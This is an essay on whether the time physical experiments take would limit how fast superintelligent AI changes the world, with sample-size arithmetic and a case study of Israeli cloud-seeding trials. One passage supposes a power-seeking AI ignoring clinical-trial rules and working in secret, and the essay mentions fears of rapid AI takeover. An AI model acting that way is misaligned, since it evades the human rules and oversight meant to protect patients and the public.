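# Physical experiments as a limit on superintelligent AI

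## What a physical experiment costs in time

A physical experiment is a trial in which someone changes part of the material world and measures what follows. Drug trials, crop plots and test flights are examples. In many physical experiments, most of the time is spent waiting, such as for patients to recover or plants to grow. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this delay because it may limit how quickly a very capable AI could change the world outside its computers. Such an AI might produce more hypotheses about rainfall in an afternoon than meteorologists have in a century, but it might still have to wait for rain to find out which of them are true.

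In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026) asks what would still hold science back if machines did nearly all computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Part of the answer is that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model". That is surely right, but it leaves open how many measurements a much better reasoner would need and how long each would take, which together determine whether the delay would be minor or serious.

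*Superintelligence* means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops through which this might happen: AI improving AI software, AI designing better chips, and AI with robots building more chips. A *software intelligence explosion* is a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress driven by the first loop alone, with hardware held fixed. Its main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model, whereas new chip factories take years to build and experiments on chip hardware have to happen in the physical world. Davidson and colleagues think there is about a 50%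 chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress.

*Physical takeoff* is the period in which advanced AI speeds up change in the physical world, including in technology, industry, and medicine. It need not happen at the same pace as progress in software. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* similarly distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities grow from how fast its impact on a given domain grows, and notes that bottlenecks and deployment decisions affect the growth of impact far more than the growth of capabilities.

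The older convention was to measure takeoff speed as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. In the "fast takeoff" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014, this took minutes, hours or days. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both endpoints too hard to define and proposes measuring a physical takeoff by the pace of technological progress. The baseline is the average pace over roughly the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress at that human pace these fields would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI automated all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers.

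On Ajeya Cotra's scale, a reading of 1 means that the pace of progress has not changed. Many sceptics expect a reading a little above 1, or think AI will only keep it at 1 when it would otherwise have dropped. On what Cotra calls the classic fast view, a software explosion comes first, with little visible physical change, and then centuries' worth of technology arrives in months, weeks or even days. The "slow" view also ends in an unrecognisable world within years, but AI has to automate its own physical supply chain on the way. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Cotra saw a pretty good chance of something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050 instead of 25, which is an average reading of 400. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more modest, putting the odds at better than even, after allowing for physical experiments, that ten years will bring a hundred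 years' worth of new technology, and perhaps much more, which is a reading of at least 10. Much of the gap between these forecasts comes from rival arguments about experiments, and those arguments are hard to judge without knowing what makes an experiment slow.

### Telling an effect from luck

*Efficacy evaluation* means finding out whether an intervention causes its claimed effect, and how large the effect is. Suppose a water agency treats a storm with a substance meant to increase snowfall, and the storm leaves 11 millimetres of water on the mountains. To tell whether the treatment helped, the agency would need to know how much water the same storm would have left without it. Statisticians call this outcome the counterfactual, and the agency can't observe it because the storm passes only once. Last week's untreated storm is a poor substitute because storms differ enormously. Comparing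 all the treated storms with all the others may be worse, because the crew probably chose to treat the promising ones.

A *randomized experiment* avoids this problem by choosing at random which cases receive the treatment, here by tossing a coin for each suitable storm. Over enough storms, both groups get a similar mix of naturally wet and naturally dry ones, so they differ only by the treatment and by luck, which still has to be ruled out.

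The analyst starts from the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the treatment does nothing and that any difference between the groups is due to chance. The analyst can then make two kinds of error. The first is to report an effect that does not exist, and the *significance level* is the accepted risk of doing so, usually 5%. The second is to miss a real effect. *Statistical power* is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which still means missing one such effect in five. A trial with much less power can do harm. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for people who run field trials, warns that when such a trial finds no effect, others may take this as proof that the treatment failed.

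From these choices follows the number of cases. Call the natural spread of the outcome from case to case σ (its standard deviation), the true average effect δ, and the total number of cases n, split equally between the two groups. Leave R² at zero for a moment. Luck alone will typically push the two group averages apart by 2σ/√n, a quantity known as the standard error. For a 5% test that looks only for an increase, and for 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.49 standard errors; Djimeu and Houndolo (2016), in *Power calculation for causal inference in social science*, tabulate this multiple along with others. Setting δ equal to 2.49 × 2σ/√n and solving for n gives, with the multiple unrounded and R² put back in:

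**n ≈ 24.7 × σ²(1 − R²) / δ²**

A test for changes in either direction would need 31.4 instead of 24.7. Djimeu and Houndolo want anyone who uses the one-sided test to justify the choice from prior knowledge.

Because n is proportional to 1/δ², halving the effect quadruples the number of cases needed, and an effect a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many. J-PAL points out that if only half of the group assigned to treatment receives it, the measured average effect halves, so the trial again needs four times as many cases. Cloud-seeding experiments that release particles upwind of a mountain have this problem, because the particles may not reach the right layer of cloud.

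Intelligence enters through R², the share of the natural variation that a *control variate* predicts. A control variate is a measurement or forecast, unaffected by the treatment, that the analyst uses to subtract predictable variation from the outcome. If a forecast made before the coin toss predicted 14 millimetres and 15 fell, the analyst works with the difference of 1 millimetre instead of the full 15. Companies that test changes to their websites do this routinely, using each user's past behaviour as the forecast. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) shows that, with the best possible weight on the control variate, the variance shrinks by a fraction equal to the square of the control variate's correlation with the outcome. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes only a quarter of the variance, while one of 0.9 removes 81%.

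In a worked example from Djimeu and Houndolo, a trial of apprenticeships in Kisumu, Kenya, with 1,000 participants can detect a gain in yearly earnings as small as about 426 shillings. If the researchers use earlier schooling to predict half of the variation in earnings, the same trial can detect a gain as small as 301 shillings. In medicine, *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020) shows how a smaller trial can match the power of a larger one by adjusting for a prognostic score, a prediction of how each patient would fare.

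The returns also grow as prediction improves. Raising R² from 0 to 0.5 halves the number of cases needed, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 divides it by ten. With perfect prediction, nobody would need a control group. The US National Academies' *Evaluation Requirements for Weather Modification* (2003) notes that meteorologists who could forecast clouds perfectly would just compare each treated storm with its forecast. They would need a complete model of the cloud and instruments good enough to start the model off correctly, and the committee expected neither in the foreseeable future. Better forecasting also can't remove the part of σ that comes from measurement error. A rain gauge is fairly accurate where it stands, but an area's average rainfall estimated from a few gauges has large errors.

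### From cases to years

Few experimenters get the answer they need from one trial. A *round* is one cycle of designing an experiment, running it, and learning from the result before the next can be designed. Let k be the number of rounds. Let r be the number of usable occasions that one site offers per year, and m the number of independent sites. The *outcome lag* L is the time between an intervention and the moment its result can be measured. Then, roughly:

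**calendar time ≈ k × ( n / (r × m) + L )**

In an invented example, storms over a mountain range leave 10 millimetres of water on average, with a spread of 6, and a treatment adds 1 millimetre. The range gets 30 suitable storms a year, and the snow measurements take half a year to collect and check. The team expects to need two rounds, one to find out which storms respond and one to confirm the result.

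| Design | Cases per round | Years per round | Years for two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range, no forecast | 889 | 30.1 | 60.3 |
| One range, forecast predicts 75% of the variation | 222 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| Ten independent ranges, same forecast | 222 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| As above, but the treatment adds only 0.5 mm | 889 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

Better forecasting and more mountains therefore cut the time from sixty years to two and a half. Cutting it further is harder, because even a forecast good enough to bring n close to zero would leave two lags of half a year each.

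Better thinking might lower k by ruling out bad designs before anyone tests them, lower n through better forecasts, and raise δ, for instance by picking the storms most likely to respond. Money and machines can raise m, but only within limits, because extra sites add less information when they aren't independent. If one storm crosses ten sites and a single coin toss decides whether all of them are treated, much of the new data repeats the old. The same problem arises in trials on people. J-PAL calculates that with groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.07 between members of a group, a trial that randomizes whole groups needs about four times as many people as one that randomizes individuals.

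Nature may fix the other two quantities, r and L, though how firmly depends on the field. In a chemistry laboratory, a robot that works through the night raises r, and *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) models about a 25-fold speed-up for the mainly physical tasks of biomedical research. Researchers who study winter storms can't raise r in this way, because they can't produce more storms.

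*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) separates thinking from waiting more sharply than this. In its simulations, intelligence affects only which hypothesis an agent tests next, and every test takes the same time for every agent. An agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time in a "physical" setting, where a test took 100 units, and 9.4 in a "digital" one, where a test took 1. The result is valid within the model, but it follows mostly from the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test. In the terms used here, Luuk lets intelligence reduce k but holds the length of a round constant. This is accurate where L dominates that length, but where the length depends mostly on n, as in the first row of the table, a better forecaster finishes the same test sooner.

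### Why clouds are a good place to look

*Cloud seeding* means releasing particles, usually silver iodide, into clouds to make them produce more rain or snow. Droplets in cold clouds often stay liquid well below 0 °C, because above about −40 °C a droplet freezes only if it touches ice or a particle with a similar crystal structure. Few natural particles have such a structure, but silver iodide does, and it works at relatively high temperatures, so each grain that meets these droplets can start an ice crystal. Air that is just moist enough to keep a droplet from evaporating is more than moist enough for ice to grow, so vapour settles on the crystals while the droplets evaporate to replace it. The crystals soon become heavy enough to fall, and they reach the ground as snow, or as rain if they melt on the way.

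In 1946 Vincent Schaefer, who worked under the chemist Irving Langmuir at General Electric, used dry ice to turn a supercooled cloud in a laboratory chamber to ice, and then did the same to a real cloud from an aircraft. His colleague Bernard Vonnegut soon found that silver iodide also worked, and Langmuir became the method's most prominent advocate.

The flights were persuasive, and for the simplest clouds they hardly needed statistics. As the National Academies explain, a layer of supercooled stratus is uniform over a wide area and changes slowly, so a crew could drop dry ice into it, watch ice crystals appear where and when theory predicted, and repeat the test as often as it liked. In the sample-size formula, this means δ is very large relative to σ. An effect three times the natural spread takes about three cases to detect.

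But some eighty years later, people still dispute whether seeding puts a useful amount of extra water on the ground. Small gains are hard to detect because rain and snow vary so much naturally. Geerts and Rauber (2022), in *Glaciogenic Seeding of Cold-Season Orographic Clouds to Enhance Precipitation*, think the physical basis for seeding winter clouds over mountains is now robust. Seeding operators typically quote gains of 5% to 15%, but Geerts and Rauber object that no study has firmly measured the full effect, for a single storm or for a season. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024) calls the benefits "unproven". According to The Water Report's *Exploring the Potential and Challenges of Cloud Seeding for Precipitation Enhancement*, the office reads the research as allowing for up to 20% more precipitation under the best conditions. In some studies,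 though, the effect "was not distinguishable from zero" (quoted in The National, 2025).

Lack of effort does not explain this. Researchers ran many randomized trials, including a series in Israel that began in 1961, and the US government spent about $68 million in 2024 dollars on weather modification in fiscal year 1978 alone, according to a GAO figure cited in Gizmodo's *Feds Say the Technology They Use to Control the Weather Doesn't Work*. The basic mechanism was also understood from the start. Weather modification therefore comes close to isolating the time it takes to find out whether something works, which makes it a useful test of how far intelligence can shorten that time. It is also a harsh test, because the effects are small, the noise is large, and the weather determines r. Plenty of technologies that would matter in a physical takeoff, such as a new explosive or a faster chip,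 look more like dry ice in stratus, because one or two trials show whether they work and the time is spent on k and L.

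## The arguments over whether intelligence can replace experiments

The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking hard enough about a problem will solve it. His essay *Thinkism* (2008), on The Technium, attacks a story then popular among people who expected superintelligence soon. In the story, a new AI takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, then emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later a courier brings the parts of a self-assembling nanomachine. Kelly guesses that not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared. Nobody has collected most of the data that a cure for ageing would require, and experiments on living things take what he calls "calendar time", because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Simulating the cell doesn't avoid this delay, since someone still has to check the simulation against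 experiments on real cells.

One piece of that story has since come true. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories measure them. But DeepMind had trained it on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over some fifty years. Both sides can cite AlphaFold as evidence, because it can often replace an experiment on a new protein but depends on the many experiments done before it.

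Views like Kelly's are now common. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect human-level systems very soon but think the physical world will change slowly.

### Amdahl's law

Kelly's argument has an arithmetical form, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave in 1967 for a different purpose. Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time. Let w be the share of a project that consists of unavoidable waiting, and let everything else go s times faster. Then:

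**speed-up = 1 / ( w + (1 − w) / s )**

Suppose people spend seven years of a ten-year project thinking and three years waiting for results. Infinitely fast thinking would cut the project to 3 years, a 3.3-fold speed-up, which is the most that faster thinking alone can give. Thinking ten times faster would save nearly as much time, cutting the project to 3.7 years, a 2.7-fold speed-up. Thinking a hundred times faster would cut it to 3.07 years.

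By the same formula, a project can finish ten times sooner only if waiting takes up at most a tenth of the old timetable. In the interview with Wiblin, Cotra thought an average speed-up of 400 times fairly likely. Unless much of that extra progress comes from running more projects at once, waiting can take up at most a quarter of one per cent of the old timetable.

Both sides accept this arithmetic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think the limit is weak, explain it in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, and no vehicle can cut it below the hour spent in the shop. They dispute that the hour in the shop is fixed. If better planning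 reduced the three years of waiting in the ten-year project to three months, the maximum speedup would rise from 3.3-fold to 40-fold.

### Why the wait might be hard to shorten

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, considers what would limit millions of AI systems that were each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. He expects factors other than intelligence to hold them back, just as an air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five: the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws.

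The speed of the outside world is a limit Kelly also describes, but Amodei adds that many experiments have to be done in sequence because each builds on the last. A project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum length that intelligence cannot reduce. In the terms of the last section, the outcome lag L has a minimum and the number of rounds k stays above one. Probably the best reply, also from Amodei, is that such limits weaken over time. For example, AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. Developing those methods would take experiments too, but these would only need to be done once.

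Missing data is a harder problem for an intelligence that can only reason. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (Plesa, 2026) describes a different kind of shortage in biology. An instrument can be fast, leave the cell alive, or measure many things at once, but today's instruments manage at most two of these. The best way to study a white blood cell as it chases bacteria is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables once. Nobody can confidently work out the rest of the chase from that one snapshot alone.

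But Amodei thinks intelligence matters a great deal in inventing instruments. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique for measuring or altering cells. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck, and most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once. This is an informed guess by someone who used to work in the field. It also relies on successes, and ideas that looked just as promising but failed in the laboratory are harder to count.

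Complexity also limits prediction. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If they double every day, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days, however intelligent the forecaster is. The usual reply is that engineers can choose designs that behave predictably. People can predict what a bridge will do next month but not what the weather will do, partly because they designed the bridge to be predictable. This helps an AI that builds its own machines more than one that has to work with an existing system, such as a storm or a human body.

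In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on human constraints. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did when factories switched from steam to electricity. Developers learn what a product gets wrong largely from its use. Where mistakes can kill, as with self-driving cars, developers extend that use slowly and therefore learn slowly.

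That is a good description of companies that want to obey the law and keep their customers, but a worse one of an AI that is trying to gain power. Amodei says that an AI with good values would respect such constraints, and he leaves AIs without good values to discussions of risk. An AI that ignored the rules on clinical trials could skip months of paperwork, but its patients would respond to treatment no faster. If it had to work in secret, it would probably also have fewer laboratories.

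Nobody in this debate disputes physical laws. These laws make some things impossible, but many technologies are still far from the limits they set.

*AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) draws on experience at comma, a company whose product is about as complex as a mobile phone, to argue that the speed of the humans is generally not what limits hardware work. Suppliers send the wrong part, devices fail at random after twenty minutes, and chips warp in the oven that solders them to the board. Goods from China take three weeks by boat, and a factory takes three months to make a chip. He calls all of these problems manageable. Paying more can shorten some of the delays, as he notes, since air freight is faster than the boat. The three months for a chip are harder to shorten this way, but one batch can carry many designs, so a team that knows in advance what it wants to learn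 needs fewer batches.

*Sensor-actuator bandwidth*, a term from the online forum LessWrong, is roughly how quickly an agent can act on something and see what happened. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, compares two actions open to an AI agent. It can compile a program and read detailed error messages within milliseconds, or it can hire someone to order a protein from a synthesis laboratory, which is far slower. The old fear that an AI might go from human level to world-destroying nanotechnology in seconds assumed that it would become clever enough to get nanotechnology right at the first attempt, without first passing through a stage where it could succeed only by trial and error. In the notation used here, this assumes that k equals one. Quinn complains that philosophers of science have not found good ways to measure how hard different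 fields are. The lack of such measures is a large part of why people can disagree so much about k.

Ramez Naam is sceptical about an earlier step, how clever the AI becomes. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) sums up the reasons: AI automates only short stretches of AI research, each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up than the last, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and progress shows no sign of accelerating.

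METR, an AI evaluation organisation, has since reported evidence against the last of these. After three months inside Anthropic, it concluded that progress there had sped up, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Smith cautions that METR relied on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of progress. Even if Naam is right, the question about experiments remains. In his introduction to Naam's essay, Smith expects AI to far surpass people in most respects before long, with or without an explosion, and such an AI would still have to find out what works.

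### Substitutes for an experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people run as many experiments as they do because experimenting often takes less effort than thinking. Software engineers try things constantly, since a failed test takes only seconds. Engineers who build space probes can't do this, so they spend years getting the design right and include instruments general enough for experiments that nobody has thought of yet. If thinking took thousands of times less effort, researchers in every field might work more like probe engineers.

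This is a serious objection to any estimate of w taken from present-day projects. But the probe engineers could rely on the physics of spaceflight, which is exceptionally well understood, and they still shake, heat and freeze their hardware on the ground for months before launch.

The supplement then lists ways thought can substitute for tests. They can be grouped under seven headings and work through different mechanisms.

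*Reusing existing data* means finding the answer in earlier observations. It can eliminate an entire round of experiments if someone recorded the relevant data.

*Finding a faster test* shortens L. A doctor who measures blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes gets an answer in weeks. That answer is right only if a drug's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes, and finding that out requires running some trials that wait for the strokes.

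*Running many noisy tests in parallel* lets a hundred crude tests match one that is ten times as precise, as long as their errors are independent. If the errors of every pair of tests have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of tests gives no more precision than ten independent ones.

*Combining tests* means changing several things at once and separating their effects afterwards. Statisticians have long done this with factorial designs, in which a separate coin toss decides whether each case gets each treatment. If the effects add up, a trial of five treatments needs no more cases than a trial of one. But treatments can also alter one another's effects, and detecting such an interaction takes four times as many cases as detecting a main effect of the same size.

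*Building faster apparatus* would shorten the wait itself. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ordering a single bacterium that carries the genes for every drug on the list, so that one laboratory order replaces many. They also point to the Human Genome Project, which finished ahead of schedule after its methods improved.

*Simulating* moves the experiment into a computer. The best current example comes from robotics. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company Figure gathered what it described as years of simulated walking practice in a few hours, and that its real robot then walked without any adjustment. It also reports that the same approach works less well for many other tasks, because the simulation differs from the world in ways that matter to the task, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap.

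*Building something that works under every hypothesis* avoids the need for a test. An engineer who is unsure how strong a beam is can use a thicker one. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest taking the ten best guesses about how the world works and making a device that works under all of them. That may be feasible for ten guesses, but ten separate yes-or-no questions give 1,024 combinations, and in some cases no single design will work for all the possibilities. If a drug cures patients under one theory of the disease but harms them under a rival theory, somebody has to find out which theory is true.

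### What general relativity can and can't show

Yudkowsky made a bolder version of this case in 2008, in a short story called *That Alien Message*. In the story, a humanity much cleverer than today's receives pictures from another universe, about ten years apart, and deduces a great deal about that universe from the first few. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading hypothesis.

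Yudkowsky and Soares return to Einstein in the supplement, where they say that general relativity went eight years without a test on new data, until astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun in May 1919 and found that their light had bent as predicted. They argue that the lack of a test delayed nothing, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right. It explained a drift in the orbit of Mercury that Newton's theory got wrong.

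The figure of eight years is wrong, but correcting it helps their argument. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, he published an early prediction for the bending of starlight that was half the right size. He found the mistake by working out the rest of the theory, before anyone had managed to measure the bending.

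General relativity shows that a very good thinker can sometimes get ahead of the data, but it is an unusually favourable case. Once the strength of ordinary gravity is known, the theory has no adjustable quantities left when it is applied to Mercury, and it predicts the 43 seconds of arc per century of drift in the planet's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. A wrong theory would have been very unlikely to match that number by chance. A model of a cloud or a human body has dozens or thousands of adjustable quantities, and many different settings will fit the old data equally well but predict different outcomes.

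Noise makes this worse, and one can calculate by how much. Take the invented mountain range from the last section, where seeding adds 1 millimetre and the natural spread is 6. Suppose an ideal reasoner knows the natural average and spread exactly, and only has to decide whether seeding adds 1 millimetre or nothing. If the totals follow a bell curve and seeding does work, each seeded storm raises the logarithm of the odds in its favour by an average of:

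**δ² / 2σ² = 1 / 72**

The odds rise by about 1.4% per storm, so going from even odds to 20 to 1 takes around 216 storms. This is fewer than the 889 in the earlier table, mainly because that trial needed half its storms to establish the natural average. No reasoner can get more than 1.4% per storm out of the rainfall totals, because they contain no more information. It can do better only by explaining more of the natural variation. A forecast that explains 75% of that variation reduces the number to 54 storms, and one that explains 99% reduces it to about two. For clouds, the argument therefore depends on whether intelligence could produce such a forecast from the instruments available.

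The example of satellite clocks is also less simple than the supplement suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers prepared for both possibilities by giving GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. On NTS-2, a test satellite launched in 1977, the engineers instead fitted a correction that they could switch on later. This prepared them for both possibilities, but they also ran the experiment. They let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days, saw that it gained time at almost exactly the rate Einstein's theory predicted, and then switched the correction on.

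The case of CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that is now the basis of a gene-editing tool, lies between those of Mercury and the clouds. Amodei mentions that CRISPR had been known since the 1980s and that people took another 25 years to see its use. In 1987 biologists saw only an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. In 2005 several groups compared sequences already in databases and noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested an immune system. Experiments confirmed this in 2007. A better thinker might have made the comparison sooner, though not before other people had sequenced enough viruses. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence to need confirming experiments less often than people do.

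### The contrast with mathematics

In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof quickly, the result has no noise, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. AI has made rapid progress there. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by the autumn of 2026 it had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, in 88 hours.

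People who think the limit is weak see this as a sign of what happens when thinking is no longer scarce. Mathematicians had spent decades on some of these problems, and more thinking turned out to be what they needed. Patel expects AI research to go the same way, because researchers can measure success quickly, for example by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) also proposes a test similar to Yudkowsky's webcam example, which would measure how fast an AI trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity. The test would be hard, since those texts would lack evidence such as the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers didn't discover until 1859.

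The other side points to the fields where AI has made less progress. Lee finds large gains in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity but only modest effects in other professions, and expects the sim-to-real gap to preserve this difference for some years. Patel concedes much of this, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything else. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* goes further, arguing that nobody becomes good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that this supply comes only from slow contact with the real world. The mathematical results count somewhat against this, since AI got very far on problems that people had already written down. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence so far that AI can pose powerful new questions.

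Even software runs into this difficulty once people are using it. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes how its AI model, Claude, rewrote the core of the system that customers use to reach the company's models. The first version took about a week. Making sure that it behaved like the old one was harder, because users of a live system come to rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic could compare the new system with the old one and have teams of AI agents track down the differences, but someone who seeds a cloud has no unseeded copy of the storm for comparison.

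Whether AI's success in mathematics would carry over to experimental fields depends on how it solved the problems. Patel credits "incredible persistence" and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Persistence helps when failed attempts use little time and few resources, and it would help much less in a field where each failure takes a winter. The ability to connect ideas should carry over, because it makes the first design more likely to be a good one. Nobody seems to have measured how much each contributed to the mathematical results, so both sides can still cite them.

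Evidence on the substitutes themselves has to come from physical fields, where people have already tried most of them.

| Substitute | What it would reduce | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse existing data | Rounds (k) | New analyses of old records, followed by fresh trials of what the analysts concluded |
| Find a faster test | Outcome lag (L) | Cases in which researchers measured both the quick sign and the slow outcome |
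| Run many noisy tests in parallel | Time to collect n cases | Results from many sites, with a check on whether their errors are independent |
| Combine tests | Cases per question | Trials of several treatments at once, with later trials of each one alone |
| Build faster apparatus | Time per case, and L | Length of whole projects before and after automation, as well as time per test |
| Simulate | Rounds and cases | Predictions published before an experiment and compared with its result |
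| Build for every hypothesis | The need to test at all | Performance of devices that engineers built before they knew which theory was true |

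## Rain experiments in Israel, 1961 to 2020

The Israeli rain trials are a fair test of whether a good enough reasoner can replace new experiments by rereading old ones. Israeli scientists ran four randomized trials of cloud seeding between 1961 and 2020. They also argued for more than twenty years over what the early trials had shown, mostly by reanalyzing data from the same rain gauges. One can therefore compare the best possible reading of the early records with the results of the trial that Israel eventually ran to settle the matter.

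### Two trials that seemed to agree

Israel 1 ran from February 1961 to April 1967 and covered 364 days. It had two target areas, one in the north and one in the centre of the country, with a buffer zone between them. Each day chance decided which of the two areas the crews would seed, and the other went without. Statisticians call this a *crossover design*, and they summarised Israel 1 with a root double ratio:

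**effect = √( (N₁ / N₀) × (C₁ / C₀) )**

Here N₁ is the north's average rain on days when crews seeded the north, and N₀ is its average on the other days. C₁ and C₀ are the centre's corresponding averages for days when crews seeded the centre and for the other days. Multiplying N₁/N₀ by C₁/C₀ tends to cancel chance differences in the weather. If the days randomly assigned to the north happened to be 20% rainier across the whole country, N₁/N₀ would rise by a factor of 1.2. Those days are also the centre's unseeded days, so C₁/C₀ would fall by the same factor.

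The result was 1.15, or 15% more rain. The *p-value* was 0.009, meaning that if seeding did nothing, chance would produce a result this large less than once in a hundred such trials. *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment* (Benjamini, Givati and colleagues, 2023) gives these figures in a review of the whole series.

Israel 2 was meant to confirm this result. It covered 388 days between 1969 and 1975, again with a northern target and a southern one that included the centre of the country. In the north the aircraft now flew farther inland, which left a strip of coast upwind of the silver iodide. Analysts could use rain on that strip as a control variate and judge the north on its own, by checking whether rain increased more in the hills than on the coast on seeded days. They found a gain of 13%, with a p-value of 0.028.

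Routine seeding of the north began in November 1975. Rangno and Hobbs (1995) recall in *A New Look at the Israeli Cloud Seeding Experiments* that the two trials seemed for a time to be "a unique demonstration" that seeding could increase rainfall.

### The southern half of Israel 2

The early analyses of Israel 2 covered only the northern target. Gabriel and Rosenfeld (1990), in *The second Israeli rainfall stimulation experiment*, analysed both targets and found that the apparent gain of 13% in the north came with an equally strong apparent loss in the south, of about 15%. The crossover formula takes the square root of 1.13 times 0.85, which gives roughly 0.98, or no effect. Gabriel and Rosenfeld divided the days in various ways but could reach no "unequivocal conclusion". Seeding might have had opposite effects in the two areas, or chance might have produced the southern loss alone, or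 both results.

So whether Israel 2 confirmed Israel 1 depended on the choice of analysis. The crossover analysis is the better test, because it had produced the Israel 1 result that needed confirming.

Rangno and Hobbs think chance explains both trials. In Israel 1, they point out, seeded days were also rainier in places that the seeding could hardly have affected, such as the coast a few kilometres downwind of the aircraft and parts of Lebanon, Syria and Jordan. In Israel 2, rain was heavier over a wide region on days when crews seeded the north, except on a small stretch of the northern coast. Analysts had chosen their control stations from that stretch after the experiment began, and because it was unusually dry, the comparison exaggerated how wet the hills were.

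In *Reassessment of rain enhancement experiments and operations in Israel including synoptic considerations*, Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2010) looked for the cause in weather maps. Deep low-pressure systems bring strong westerly winds, which carry rain clouds inland to the hills. In Israel 2, such systems lay over the region on 41% of the seeded days and 28% of the unseeded ones. Levin and colleagues then made the same comparison of hills with coast in central Israel, about 100 kilometres to the south, using the north's list of seeded days. They found an apparent effect of 15% there, slightly more than the 13% in the north. Central Israel is an imperfect comparison because crews seeded it on the days when they didn't seed the north, but earlier analyses had found that this seeding didn't increase rainfall.

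Ben-Zvi, Rosenfeld and Givati (2011), in *Comment on "Reassessment of rain experiments and operations in Israel"*, answered that storm types explain less than half of the northern effect. They also objected that Levin and colleagues had ignored Israel 1, whose crossover design protects against this kind of bias. However, the design protects against it only when the extra rain falls evenly on both targets, and Rangno and Hobbs had already given reasons to think that chance had favoured the centre in Israel 1.

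Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2011), in *Reply to comment by Ben-Zvi, A., D. Rosenfeld and A. Givati*, say that nobody could reanalyse Israel 1 any more. An earlier team had asked for the daily data and learned that it was on old computer tapes and would be difficult or impossible to recover. Levin and colleagues also doubt that anyone can separate the effect of storms from the effect of seeding in the north. In an analysis by one of them, 20 weather variables explained only about 43% of the variation in the ratio of hill rain to coastal rain across 420 rain events. And if storms explained only part of the northern gain, they would also explain only part of the southern loss. Seeding would then have had to reduce rain in the south by about 9%, but the next trial there found no such loss.

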